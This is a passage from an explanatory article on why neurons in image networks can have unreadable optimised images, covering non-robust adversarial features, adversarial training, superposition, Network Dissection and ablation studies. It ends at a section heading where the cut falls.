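| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
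|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. Restricted ImageNet groups ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal, and dogs make up over half of those classes, so the accuracy of random guessing there is less clear.

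The fixed rule gives lower scores but stronger evidence. With random targets, the small changes may also have made visible features slightly informative, and Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis that found a small effect of this kind. Under the fixed rule, the visible content was paired with the wrong label. A network that learned to call cat-shaped things trucks would do badly on real photographs, so the 43.7% accuracy must have come from changes that people can hardly see.

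They also tried the reverse. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until it produced nearly the same activations in the second-to-last layer of a network trained to resist small changes to its input. Ordinary training on the resulting images produced a classifier that was accurate and fairly robust. When they matched activations in an ordinary network instead, the images still looked like the unrelated starting images. A classifier trained on those images was accurate on real photographs but barely robust.

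A neuron that detects a pattern people cannot name could have an optimised image that looks like static. Regularisers would then remove part of what the neuron detects, an objection that Ilyas and colleagues make to image priors in general. They conclude that people can't get explanations that are both meaningful and faithful without changing how the network learns. *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Abello et al., 2021) reports that middle and high frequencies are disproportionately important to convolutional networks, so some of the fine detail that regularisers suppress may be signal.

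But the experiments tested whole networks, and a feature in this sense needn't correspond to a neuron. Static can also come from the search or from a quirk of one network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls adversarial examples "adversarial bugs" if they exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights without using features of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the original interpretation by comparing how such features behave under different kinds of training.

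Comparing networks can help distinguish a signal in the data from a quirk of one network, because different networks can learn the same signal, while a quirk of one should rarely affect another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the fixed-rule images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the kinds that had learned most from those images. One could similarly check whether a neuron's static affects a separately trained network.

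### Training the network to ignore small changes

Adversarial training makes a network less dependent on faint signals. For each training image, it looks for the small change that increases the error most, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here *L* is the error and *ε* limits the size of the change.

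In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 this way and ran unregularised activation maximisation on neurons in its second-to-last layer. The images showed recognisable things such as stripes or red limbs. For a given neuron, the same concept appeared whether the search started from noise or from different photographs, and it also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most.

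With an ordinary ResNet-50, the same search produced images that looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image. Regularisers improved the images for ordinary networks but didn't reveal consistent concepts. As an example, Engstrom and colleagues reproduced images from *Feature Visualization* that show the corresponding layer of GoogLeNet. *Feature Visualization* had remarked that these neurons didn't seem to match meaningful ideas.

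The recognisable objects in the adversarially trained network's images must have come from the network itself, because the search used no image prior that could have added them. Both ResNets had the same architecture and went through the same search, so training must explain why only one produced readable images.

The two-number example shows what changes. Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training in their model replaces the variances Σ with

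$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and *λ* generally gets smaller as the adversary is allowed larger changes. With *λ* = 4, the variances become about 1.46 and 0.31, and the weights change from (1, 20) to about (0.69, 0.66). An image prior could have hidden the second number in the picture, but the network would still have given it a weight of 20. Adversarial training lowers the weight itself.

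In another experiment, Engstrom and colleagues changed a photograph until its activations in the second-to-last layer nearly matched those of an unrelated photograph. The changed picture still looked almost exactly like the original when they used the ordinary network, but came to resemble the other photograph when they used the adversarially trained one. Two images that look the same to people can therefore produce very different activations in an ordinary network.

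The readable images don't explain the ordinary network's neurons, though, because adversarial training produces a different network with different neurons. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a prior on what the network learns, since it discourages the network from relying on changes that people ignore. They judged the images by eye, but some of their examples show randomly chosen neurons, and the results of the later human experiments with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 match their judgement.

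### Varied training data

The variety of a network's training data also affects what it learns. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a convolutional network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They found interpretable features mainly in the third of five convolutional layers, which detects objects such as coins and saw blades. The arrangement of these objects varies between the game's randomly generated levels, but the game has only a few basic visual patterns and simple rules.

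This led them to the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network usually develops interpretable features at some level of abstraction, such as that of objects, when its training data vary enough at that level, and usually doesn't otherwise. The reasoning is that when the data vary little, the network can memorise details instead of learning something general. Variety alone isn't always enough, because a feature also has to be useful for the task.

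To test the hypothesis, they varied the number of training levels across seven settings and trained two networks at each. Two researchers, who were not told the number of levels, independently judged eight features per network on whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the network's prediction of success made sense. The table averages the published results.

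| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

The networks trained on few levels completed nearly all of those levels but failed many new ones. A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how much time remained in each level, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

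The increase is large compared with the disagreement between raters, but the experiment has weaknesses. The raters could sometimes infer the number of levels from the network's predictions, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues still consider the hypothesis "highly unproven".

More variety made the features easier to interpret from game scenes, but not from optimised images. Beyond the first layer, activation maximisation produced only clouds of colour, even for the fully trained network. Hilton and colleagues changed the amount of jitter, penalised extreme colours, tried other objectives, randomised the game's graphics and briefly tried adversarial training, but nothing noticeably helped. They suspect the network recognises objects from small configurations of pixels. Such shortcuts work in the game but behave unpredictably on the far wider range of images activation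 maximisation can produce.

The features nevertheless had a function. When the researchers edited the weights to remove the saw-blade feature, the share of levels lost to saw blades rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other kinds of failure barely changed. The optimised images were therefore unreadable even in a layer where people could name features and predict the effect of removing them.

### Positions, quantities and absences

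Some properties are easy to describe but hard to show in an image. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports features that respond to a particular row, column or patch of the image. If a feature is active in the third row regardless of what is there, there is no particular pattern for the optimisation to produce. A map of the feature's average activation at each position does show the preference.

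A feature can also respond to different things at different positions. CoinRun displays the character's speed as a grey square in the top left corner, and one coin feature also responded to that square when it was white. Hilton and colleagues discovered this by finding the scene that activated the feature most strongly at each position. The single scene with the strongest activation overall could have shown only a coin.

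Quantities are hard to recognise from one optimised image, because the image can show at most one point on a scale and the viewer has to guess which property matters. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) describes earlier work on Inception-V1 that found activations changing with the number of fruit, the number of people and the blurriness of foliage.

A preference for blur is especially hard to recognise in an optimised image. Entezari and Bair (2019) discuss neurons in V4, an area of the visual cortex, that researchers had thought responded to shape but that turned out to prefer a moderate amount of blur. If an artificial neuron had this preference, its optimised image should look blurry, and people would probably attribute the blur to the regulariser. MACO couldn't show the preference well either, because it fixes the strength of every frequency in advance.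 A preference for a certain overall contrast is also hard to see, because many methods fix or penalise contrast.

A neuron may also respond to the absence of something. Let *u* again be a pattern of length 1 and consider

$$a(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ u\cdot x)$$

Every image without the pattern *u* reaches the maximum of 1. If the starting noise doesn't contain *u*, the slope is zero and the search leaves the noise unchanged. For the slightly different neuron 1 − *u* · *x*, the search would produce −*u*, the negative of the pattern. Most people wouldn't infer "no *u*" from either picture.

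Offert gives a real example from a classifier that Yahoo built to detect pornography. The artist and researcher Gabriel Goh generated the images that the classifier rated least pornographic, and they looked like pleasant landscapes with hills and streams. Goh thought this was probably because of the negative examples used in training. Without knowing this, someone could easily mistake the neuron for a landscape detector.

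### Vision transformers

A vision transformer computes three lists of numbers for each image patch, called keys, queries and values, which it uses to pass information between patches. It then processes each patch in a feed-forward layer. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, obtained readable images from neurons in the feed-forward layers, but mostly high-frequency patterns from keys, queries and values. They regularised the images with total variation, jitter, random colour shifts and noise, and produced images for 38 models.

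Their main model has 3,072 feed-forward neurons per patch but only 768 numbers in each of the other lists. They suspect that the shorter lists hold too many concepts at once. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the two kinds of neuron also differ in function.

In transformers trained with CLIP, Ghiasi and colleagues found neurons for concepts that have a name but no single appearance. One neuron's optimised image resembled skulls and tombstones, but the photographs that activated the neuron most also included zombies and bloody weapons, which suggests a general theme of death. Another neuron seemed to respond to views from above. A third had a readable optimised image of a crowd, but that image alone would have led to the wrong explanation, because the neuron's photographs suggested that repetition mattered more than people.

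For the 2025 study of position features, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three transformers and annotated about 6,600 of the resulting features by hand. In a separate blind comparison, they and 16 non-experts found these features easier to interpret than single neurons in every layer. The results concern what people can learn from real photographs, not optimised images.

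Features in the early layers looked meaningless when people saw only whole photographs, but became interpretable once people also saw the most active patch. One detects an L-shaped corner, but only if the corner fits inside a single patch. Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret. Annotators needed considerable effort to work out that some represented the narrow space between two objects, or geometric structures such as vanishing points.

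Newer models may contain more such features. As one possible reading of their results, Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models could owe part of their performance to "superhuman" features, which are effective but hard for people to understand. If so, one might expect better models to be harder to interpret. Models that did better at image classification and at dividing images into labelled regions tended to be harder to interpret, but none of these correlations is statistically significant, and six models are too few to rule the idea in or out.

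Models whose broad categories matched human similarity judgments tended to have more interpretable features. When interpretability was measured by predicting where a feature would be active, the rank correlation was 0.84 on one set of judgments and 0.71 on another, though the second was not significant. A mismatch in categories would make features hard to name without making them superhuman.

### Names that came from careful study

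A pattern may lack a name only because nobody has looked hard enough. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and coarse detail on the other. People have no ordinary word for this pattern, but once researchers had identified it, they could name it and describe it in one sentence. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* contrasts these units with curve detectors, which surprised nobody because biologists had already found similar cells in animals.

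Curve detectors show how thorough such an explanation can be. Researchers drew artificial curves, varied their radius and orientation, and recorded the activations. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii and largely ignored colour, brightness and texture. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the researchers then set the weights of a small network by hand, and its artificial neurons responded to the test curves much as the originals did. Building a working copy is much better evidence that they understood the neurons than recognising an optimised image would be.

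The name has also been useful beyond the original neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports more curve features, at orientations between those of the known neurons. The 2025 transformer study found second-layer features that each respond to curves at a particular angle and together cover all angles.

Neuroscientists have long used sets of designed images in this way. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tested the neurons of an image network with 362 shapes from earlier experiments on the visual cortex.

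These successes mostly concern simple patterns that a researcher can draw and vary one property at a time. The gap between two objects is harder to study this way, although annotators did eventually describe that feature in words. The signals in Ilyas and colleagues' altered images are harder still, because looking longer won't help if people can't see the change. A measurement might still capture them, perhaps one based on frequencies.

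Even many failed attempts to describe a pattern do not prove that it has no short description. A name such as "texture 47" explains nothing unless people can use it to predict which new images will activate the neuron.

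## What unreadable images say about distributed coding

An optimised image may be unreadable because the network spreads its concepts over many neurons and the neuron has no meaning of its own. A failed search, a misleading maximum or a pattern that people have no name for can also make it unreadable. The image is evidence of distributed coding only if distributed codes produce unreadable images more often than local codes do.

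Bayes' rule shows how much support to expect. Let *U* stand for an unreadable image, *D* for a distributed code and *L* for a local one:

$$\frac{P(D\mid U)}{P(L\mid U)} = \frac{P(U\mid D)}{P(U\mid L)}\times\frac{P(D)}{P(L)}$$

Nobody seems to have measured these probabilities, but the 2026 pilot with a diffusion model gives a rough idea. In that test, 26 of 100 learned directions had no clear theme, although each was meant to stand for a single feature. If neurons with a local code fail as often, *P*(*U* | *L*) is 0.26. The first fraction on the right can then be at most 1/0.26, or about 3.8, even if every neuron in a distributed code has an unreadable image. Someone who started at even odds should end up no more than 79% confident that the code is distributed. Older regularisers probably leave more local neurons unreadable. If they left half unreadable, the limit would be 67%.

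The inference is wrong for some neurons. The "bell pepper" output neuron represents a single concept by design, yet the search without a regulariser produced static. The reverse inference also fails for neuron B in the cat-and-car example.

A good case for a distributed code needs evidence beyond the optimised image. The neuron should stay unreadable under several regularisers, and the photographs that activate it most shouldn't share a simple theme. Some weighted combination of neurons should identify a concept better than any single neuron does, on photographs not used to choose the weights. There should also be evidence that the network uses this combination, for example that changing the activations along it changes the output as expected.

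### Whether neurons are special directions

If neurons are only arbitrary axes, other directions in activation space should be just as meaningful. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains when to expect this. If a layer has no activation function, one can rotate its activations and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing the network's outputs. The layer's original axes therefore have no special status.

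Most layers of an image network do have an activation function, often a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It acts on each neuron separately, so the choice of axes matters. For example, a ReLU turns the activations (3, −3) into (3, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates (0, −4.24), and the ReLU turns it into (0, 0). When the architecture singles out particular axes like this, Elhage and colleagues call them a privileged basis. Such a basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

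An early experiment found no sign that neurons were special. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, chose random directions *v* and looked for the images with the largest values of

$$\phi(x)\cdot v$$

where *φ*(*x*) is the list of a layer's activations for the image *x*. They compared these with the images that activated single neurons most. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Random directions in AlexNet also seemed as meaningful as its neurons. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

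But they looked only at the images with the highest activations and judged them by eye, which is a lenient test. In the local code from the cat-and-car example, cats activate only A and cars only B, both at 3. The direction 0.8A + 0.6B has a value of 2.4 for cats and 1.8 for cars, so its top images would all show cats. It would look like a cat detector even though it responds to cars three-quarters as strongly.

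#### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a stricter test that covers a whole dataset:

1. Collect images in which people have labelled 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. The concepts range from colours and textures to objects and scenes.
2. For each neuron, find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
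3. Enlarge the neuron's map of activations to the size of the image and mark the region *M* above that level.
4. For each concept, measure how well *M* overlaps with the labelled region *L*, adding up over all the images:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

5. Give the neuron the label with the highest overlap, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

The threshold is low. If a neuron marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 100, and the two regions share 10, the overlap is 10/190, or 0.053, which is enough for the neuron to count as a lamp detector.

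The researchers then applied random rotations to the 256 neurons in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The rotated directions matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original neurons had. Smaller rotations reduced the number of concepts by less. Rotation should have made no difference if all directions were equally meaningful.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and again found a clear drop in the number of axes that matched a concept. Retraining the layers above the rotated activations raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. The network could therefore use the rotated code almost as well as the original, even though far fewer of its axes matched a concept.

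The longer study also helps to explain the disagreement with the 2013 result, because top images can make a mixed direction look much more selective than it is. In one example, the top images for a rotated direction seemed to show heads consistently, but over the whole dataset the direction matched heads less well than a single neuron did.

People could describe many of the neurons in these networks. Bau and colleagues report that raters agreed with a description written from photographs for 194 of the 256 neurons in the fifth layer, and for 882 of 1,376 (64%) across all five convolutional layers. This is hard to reconcile with a code in which neurons are arbitrary axes. However, the rotation experiment compares neurons only with random directions, and a carefully chosen direction might be easier to interpret than either.

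### How many neurons a concept needs

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for such directions. For each concept they learned a weight for every neuron in a layer and predicted where the concept appears by

$$M(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

Here *A*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) is the activation of neuron *k* at a given position, and *T*<sub>k</sub> is the same kind of threshold as in Network Dissection. The bracket is 1 if the activation is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, and *σ* again turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A second version used average activations to predict only whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image. The researchers tested both versions on photographs they hadn't used to learn the weights.

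For most concepts, the combination did at least as well as the best single neuron. Even for simple concepts such as colours, it was up to four times as good. Where it did worse, the cause was mainly a lack of data. In the fifth layer of AlexNet, the combination did worse than the best single neuron on 133 concepts, and 103 of these had at most 20 positive examples for learning the weights.

Fong and Vedaldi also limited the number of neurons in a combination. For locating a concept with fifth-layer neurons, accuracy peaked at 8 neurons for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. For recognising whether a concept was present, accuracy stopped improving by about 50 neurons for most categories, though 15 were nearly enough for scenes. Most concepts therefore needed several of the layer's 256 neurons, but not all of them.

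Despite these numbers, the individual neurons in a combination may be readable. A combination for "dog" might include separate neurons for snouts, ears and fur, each with a clear image. One fifth-layer neuron seemed to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it helps to locate three concepts but can still be described in a short phrase. Whether a code counts as local or distributed depends on the concept, since a code that is distributed for "sheep" may be local for "torso of a farm animal".

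A combination can also succeed without the network using it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that one can read many properties of the input from the activations of a network with random weights. A learned combination can therefore find information that is present in a layer but plays no part in the network's decisions.

#### What a second network learns

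Another way to test whether neurons are special is to train a second network of the same kind from a different random start. If each important feature has its own neuron, the second network should contain many of the same neurons, in a different order. If the neuron axes are arbitrary, it may have the same features but divide them among its neurons differently.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks based on AlexNet, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They paired each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose activations correlated most closely with its own. Some pairs matched almost perfectly, but many neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5.

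All three studies used versions of AlexNet, so we can put some of their results side by side:

| Convolutional layer | Neurons that people could describe from photographs | Concepts that a combination located at least as well as the best neuron | Neurons with no close match in a second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 91.6% | 17% |
| 2 | 49% | 86.8% | 37% |
| 3 | 64% | 84.0% | 63% |
| 4 | 67% | 82.3% | 92% |
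| 5 | 76% | 75.7% | 75% |

The comparison is rough, because the first column comes from a network trained on scenes and the others from networks trained on objects, but the measures clearly don't rise and fall together. People could describe two thirds of the neurons in the fourth layer, where almost no neuron had a close match in another network. A neuron can apparently be interpretable without being a feature that every similar network learns.

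A neuron with no single match in another network may still correspond to a small group of neurons there. Li and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each neuron in one network from the neurons in another, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Each prediction used an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They conclude that these layers mix local codes with slightly distributed ones. A fully distributed code would have required nearly all the neurons.

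This result doesn't extend to the third, fourth and fifth layers, where predictions were poor even without a penalty. In the fourth layer, the error was 0.478 without a penalty and 0.488 with the strongest one. The networks may have learned different features there, or training the linear map may have failed. Neurons in these deeper layers are also the most likely to respond to objects and to unrelated combinations of them.

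### Superposition

The cat-and-car example had as many neurons as concepts, so a rotation would give each concept its own axis. In superposition, no rotation can give every feature its own axis because there are more features than neurons.

The simplest case has one neuron *h* and two features, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, neither of which is ever negative:

$$h = x_1 - x_2$$

If only one feature is active at a time, a positive *h* means it is the first and a negative *h* means it is the second. The next layer can recover them as ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). If both are active at 1, they cancel and the information is lost. The input that maximises *h* contains only the first feature, so its image could be readable even though the neuron stores two features in superposition.

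Elhage and colleagues studied a larger version of this. An input in their toy model is a list of feature values. Each value is 0 with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into fewer numbers and then tries to restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each column *w*<sub>i</sub> of *W* is the direction in which the model stores feature *i*. Training adjusts *W* and the constants *b* to reduce

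$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where *I*<sub>i</sub> is the importance of feature *i*.

Without the ReLU, the model would face roughly this trade-off:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\|w_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i\ne j} I_j\,(w_j\cdot w_i)^2$$

The first sum gets smaller when the model stores more features. The second measures interference, the false signal that one feature causes when the model reads another. Interference is zero if the features' directions are perpendicular, but a layer can have only as many perpendicular directions as it has neurons. In the linear model, storing more features than there are neurons never lowers the first sum by more than it raises the second.

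The ReLU lets the model store extra features because it removes negative false signals. A negative bias *b* can remove small positive ones too. This works best when features are sparse, because few are then active together. With dense features, a model with five features and two neurons stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity, it stored four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

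### A pentagon in two neurons

Suppose the five directions have length 1 and lie 72 degrees apart. Each neuron's activation when one feature is fully active is then the cosine or sine of the feature's angle:

| Feature | Angle | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

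If activation maximisation can combine the features freely, it will switch on every feature that raises the second neuron's activation. It will set features 2 and 3 to 1 and features 4 and 5 to 0, for an activation of 0.95 + 0.59 = 1.54. Feature 1 makes no difference. If feature 2 were a cat's face and feature 3 a car door, the optimised image would mix the two.

At 90% sparsity, features 2 and 3 occur together in only 1% of inputs, and any activation above 0.95 requires both. In a real dataset the combination could be much rarer. Suppose each feature appears in one photograph in 1,000, independently of the other. Among 1.3 million photographs, about 1,300 would contain feature 2, but only about one would contain both. The nine strongest dataset examples would then mostly show feature 2 alone, and people would see a clear theme in the photographs but a mixture in the optimised image.

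The first neuron looks simpler because it lies exactly along feature 1. But features 2 and 5 also raise its activation, so its maximum has three active features and an activation of 1.62. By symmetry, the same happens for the direction of any other feature. Choosing the correct direction therefore reduces the mixing in the image but does not remove it.

The model can use such a code if, for example, *b* = −0.31. When only feature 2 is active, at 1, the model's estimate for it is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The false signals for its neighbours, features 1 and 3, are 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and those for features 4 and 5 are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. The estimate for feature 2 is too low, but it is the only one above zero.

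The model's estimates are wrong when features 1 and 3 are active together. Their directions add up to a shorter vector that points exactly along feature 2, so the model estimates 0 for features 1 and 3 and 0.31 for feature 2, which is inactive. This error is tolerable only because such combinations are rare.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes this sharing in terms of capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets to itself. One can compute it as

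$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

A feature that is perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. In the pentagon, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 0.4, and the five add up to 2, the number of neurons. In the paper's models, many features received either a full dimension or none, depending on their importance. A layer could therefore have separate neurons for important features while less important ones share neurons, producing a mix of readable and unreadable neurons.

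The pentagon comes from a toy model whose ReLU follows the compressed layer, so that layer's axes are arbitrary and the pentagon could lie at any angle. Rotating it would change the numbers in the table, but at least two features would still raise each neuron's activation. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks, and they suspect that the neat geometry is partly specific to the toy model.

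### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The idea that one neuron may respond to several features is much older than this model. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1981 and notes that neuroscientists call it mixed selectivity. Superposition is one explanation, but at least two others do not depend on the network having fewer neurons than features.

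One is misalignment, as in the cat-and-car example. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that it can occur even in a privileged basis. The training method may affect how often this happens. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of concepts that matched a neuron. They suspect that batch normalisation helps the network rotate its axes as it learns, but they didn't test this directly.

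Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident. A network's weights are random before training, so the same neuron may happen to respond best to two unrelated features. Training can then strengthen both responses. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, a 2024 review, Lecomte and colleagues proved that this can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are more neurons than features. Researchers call this incidental polysemanticity.

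A rough calculation shows why spare neurons don't prevent collisions. If *n* features each settle on one of *m* neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

If 100 features were assigned at random to 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features would share a neuron, even though there are ten times as many neurons as features. Real training doesn't assign features this way, but once two features share a neuron, there may be little pressure to separate them.

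These explanations make somewhat different predictions. If a neuron is polysemantic by accident, a network trained from another random start should usually pair different features. Li and colleagues suggested this kind of comparison for neurons that respond to both wheels and faces, to find out whether they are consistently useful or just noisy. If the same pairing kept recurring, that would be evidence against accident. Different pairings wouldn't rule out superposition, though, since a network might be able to pack the same features into its neurons in many ways.

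Another possible test is to widen a layer. If features share neurons because the layer has too few neurons, adding more should separate some of the features. Bau and colleagues increased AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 to 768 neurons and found that many more distinct concepts matched a neuron. The number didn't rise much further with 1,024 or 2,048 neurons. This result fits superposition, but the wider network also lacked the original's fully connected layers, so width wasn't the only change. The result also fits accident, because collisions become rarer as *m* grows.

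### Tests in trained networks

Much of the more direct evidence comes from language models. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 study of the Pythia models in which early neurons responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated short sequences of words. For one compound, the summed activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations. This resembles the pentagon, where no neuron identifies a feature alone but several do so together. However, the study didn't try to show that the layer had more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues add that each neuron might detect some finer property, and that the compound word might be the only input with all of these properties.

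Their survey sets a higher standard for superposition, and finding a polysemantic neuron doesn't establish either of its two conditions. The features' directions must overlap, and a single decoder, such as a linear map followed by a ReLU, must recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

Finding many readable directions isn't enough, because researchers usually look for them with sparse autoencoders and choose the size of the learned set in advance. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that the directions are the network's own features.

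One could also change the amount of superposition and see whether the neurons change with it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) varied superposition in a toy model with 1,000 features by adjusting weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights. This changed the fraction of features the model represented, at several model sizes. If unreadable neurons in an image network became more common as superposition increased, that would be much stronger evidence of a link than any single image. The experiment would have to keep the training data and the image search the same.

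For now, superposition is a plausible explanation for some unreadable neurons, and the toy model shows how it could produce a jumbled image. The evidence that networks often use combinations of neurons is much stronger than the evidence that a particular neuron is unreadable because of superposition.

### Whether unreadable neurons matter

There would be little reason to explain unreadable neurons if they did not affect the network's output. Ablation, the deletion of neurons, can test whether they do, though most studies have sorted neurons by class selectivity rather than by whether people can read their images.

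Morcos and colleagues found that selective neurons were no more important than others in a network trained on ImageNet, as they had found with smaller images. They measured how deleting neurons affected overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), by Zhou and colleagues, measured each class separately and found that deleting one neuron barely changes overall accuracy but can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes.

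Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, give an example from a VGG-16 network trained to distinguish 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer by how much deleting each one reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes. Chance accuracy is 50% on that task and 0.27% when choosing among all 365 scenes.

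| Neurons deleted | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important neurons for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, so the class is spread over several neurons, but people can interpret them. The other classes behaved similarly. Deleting the 20 most important neurons for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average. The layer has only 512 neurons for 365 classes, so the average neuron must be among the top 20 for about 14 classes.

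Bau and colleagues also compared neurons' importance with their interpretability, which comes closest to answering whether unreadable neurons matter. Neurons that were among the four most important for many classes tended to match a labelled concept better than those that were among the top four for only one class or none. Some neurons without a clear label may therefore do little, while others may be specialised for a single kind of scene.

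This is only a tendency, and it depends on the list of concepts. A neuron could be crucial for one class because it detects a pattern the list doesn't include. Another neuron could make a moderate difference to many classes without being in the top four for any of them. The labels also come from photographs, not optimised images.

#### What single deletions can miss

Two neurons may carry nearly the same information. If a later layer can use either, deleting one does no harm, but deleting both may do a lot. *Selectivity considered harmful* discusses a study in which deleting neurons one at a time showed no benefit from selective neurons, while deleting them cumulatively suggested that selective neurons did help. Small damage from one deletion is therefore not good evidence that a neuron is useless.

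In the pentagon, by contrast, deleting the second neuron makes feature 2 indistinguishable from feature 5, and feature 3 from feature 4, although the deleted neuron didn't represent any one of these features by itself. In the remaining neuron, features 2 and 5 both have an activation of 0.31, and features 3 and 4 both have −0.81. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, the same loss might be spread so thinly over many features that a test of overall accuracy would hardly detect it.

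The effect of a deletion also varies between neurons, networks and stages of training. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some neurons mattered for most classes, some for a few, and some not at all. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), deleting class-selective neurons does more damage early in training than later. Shi and colleagues report that deleting a neuron that detected French text raised the prediction error by 8% in a Pythia model with 70 million weights, but deleting a French neuron in one with 6.9 billion raised it by only 0.2%. The larger model depended far less on its French neuron, although people could still label it.

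## Explaining the same neuron by other means

When a neuron's optimised image is unreadable, people can look at a wider range of photographs, combine labelled concepts into a formula, have a language model write and test a description, or trace the neuron's connections. None of the studies below chose neurons because their optimised images were unreadable. Some covered a whole layer or a random sample, which probably included many such neurons. Others removed difficult neurons before calculating scores.

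### Photographs from the whole range

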